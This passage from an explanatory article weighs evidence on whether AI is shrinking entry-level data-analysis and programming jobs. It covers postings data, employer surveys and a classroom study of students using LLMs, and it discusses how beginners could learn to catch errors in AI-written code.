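It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The report's researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the decline began long before AI could threaten jobs on a large scale. In April 2023, LLMs could write short programs but could not carry out a long analysis on their own, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the earliest losses. It could account for more of the recent ones.

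Economists at the Royal Bank of Canada looked for an effect of AI on productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. If companies were producing as much with fewer people, productivity should rise quickly, as it did when computers and the internet spread and growth exceeded 3% a year. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.8% in the latest quarter, and the economists thought it too early to conclude that AI had permanently changed the job market. But a national average could hide large changes in a small occupation, and the country has only about 32,000 statisticians.

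### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

If AI mainly replaces routine coding, junior jobs should decline first. According to Irwin and Brown, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use a lot of AI was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The drop is modest. If entry-level jobs had averaged 20% of postings, for example, an 8% fall would bring the share to 18.4%.

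Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025) reports much larger falls in entry-level jobs, from 35% to 22% in data, 43% to 28% in software and 41% to 26% in consulting. These figures appear to be shares of the jobs in each field. All three fell by a little over a third, even though consultants program far less than software developers, so AI that writes code is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

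Employers give a more positive account. Strada's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers. In Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), 46% of the employers that had at least explored AI said they hired more beginners in 2025, and 13% said they hired fewer. Because these percentages count employers, the number of jobs could still have fallen. If 46 small companies each hired one more beginner and 13 large ones each hired ten fewer, there would be 84 fewer jobs. Growing companies may also be more likely to try AI, in which case AI would not be the reason they hired more people.

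Both accounts could be true if the jobs are changing. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an executive at the consulting firm PwC says employers now ask for different things in entry-level roles, and it concludes that young workers can't get many of those roles. Statisticians typically need a master's degree, while computer programmers typically need a bachelor's, so a fall in openings for new college graduates may affect biostatistics and programming differently.

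Much of the alarm is about programmers. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, reports a collapse in New York City postings for new computer science graduates. *Top Tech Entry Jobs are Data Analysts and Software Engineers* (2026), from an accounting trade magazine, is more encouraging for data analysts. It ranks their job among the leading entry-level jobs in technology, although the number of those jobs could still be falling. Neither article is about health care.

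Better evidence would come from tracking job postings for biostatisticians, bioinformaticians and clinical data managers over several years, and comparing employers that adopted AI early with similar ones that did not. Job titles would make this work harder to count. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* explains that standard labor statistics can miss jobs that new technologies create. A hospital might, for example, hire someone to check AI-written analyses under a title that no official category includes.

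### Will beginners learn to catch AI's mistakes?

The Stanford Social Innovation Review article describes entry-level jobs as a way to both get work done and train people. AI can do the work without training anyone. A junior analyst who spends a year cleaning data and fixing programs learns what can go wrong, and later uses that experience to review other people's work. Employers that give these routine tasks to AI may save money now but have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, because an analyst it trains can leave for another company.

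The Duke University course where Ma and Ji ran their Kaggle experiment shows one way to adapt, since it required students to work with an LLM instead of forbidding it. The results suggest that the user still matters. Students who did well on one contest tended to do well on the others, and those who used more of the four prompting strategies generally earned higher grades (a correlation of 0.67). Longer conversations with the LLM made little difference. The strategies may not have caused the better grades, since harder-working students might have tried more of them.

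The project rewarded students for predicting accurately, which is a different skill from finding mistakes. A low Kaggle score would have exposed an overfitted program, but hospital analysts usually have no such outside check. The programs also rarely removed outliers, values so extreme that they may be errors. Ma and Ji suggest that the LLMs may have put less emphasis on cleaning data, so a student who copied the LLMs' approach would get little practice in it.

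Beginners could still learn a lot from AI, for instance by asking an LLM to explain each line of a program. Ma and Ji hope that studies like theirs will help teachers use LLMs to "enhance, rather than replace, human skill development". That probably depends on whether students have to explain and test the code or only hand it in.

To measure this directly, teachers could randomly assign beginners to learn data analysis with or without an LLM, then give both groups programs with deliberate mistakes. One program might choose its variables using the test set, and another might drop patients whose values fall exactly on a cutoff, as Claude's code did in the eye study. If the students who learned with AI found fewer mistakes, that would be a reason to teach some coding by hand first.

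Courses can also teach checks that don't require fluent programming. Before running a program, a student can work out how many patients should remain after each step, then compare those numbers with the output. In the eye study, a separate count of the eyes that met the rule could have revealed that 184 were missing. Students would still need to understand the rule well enough to count correctly.
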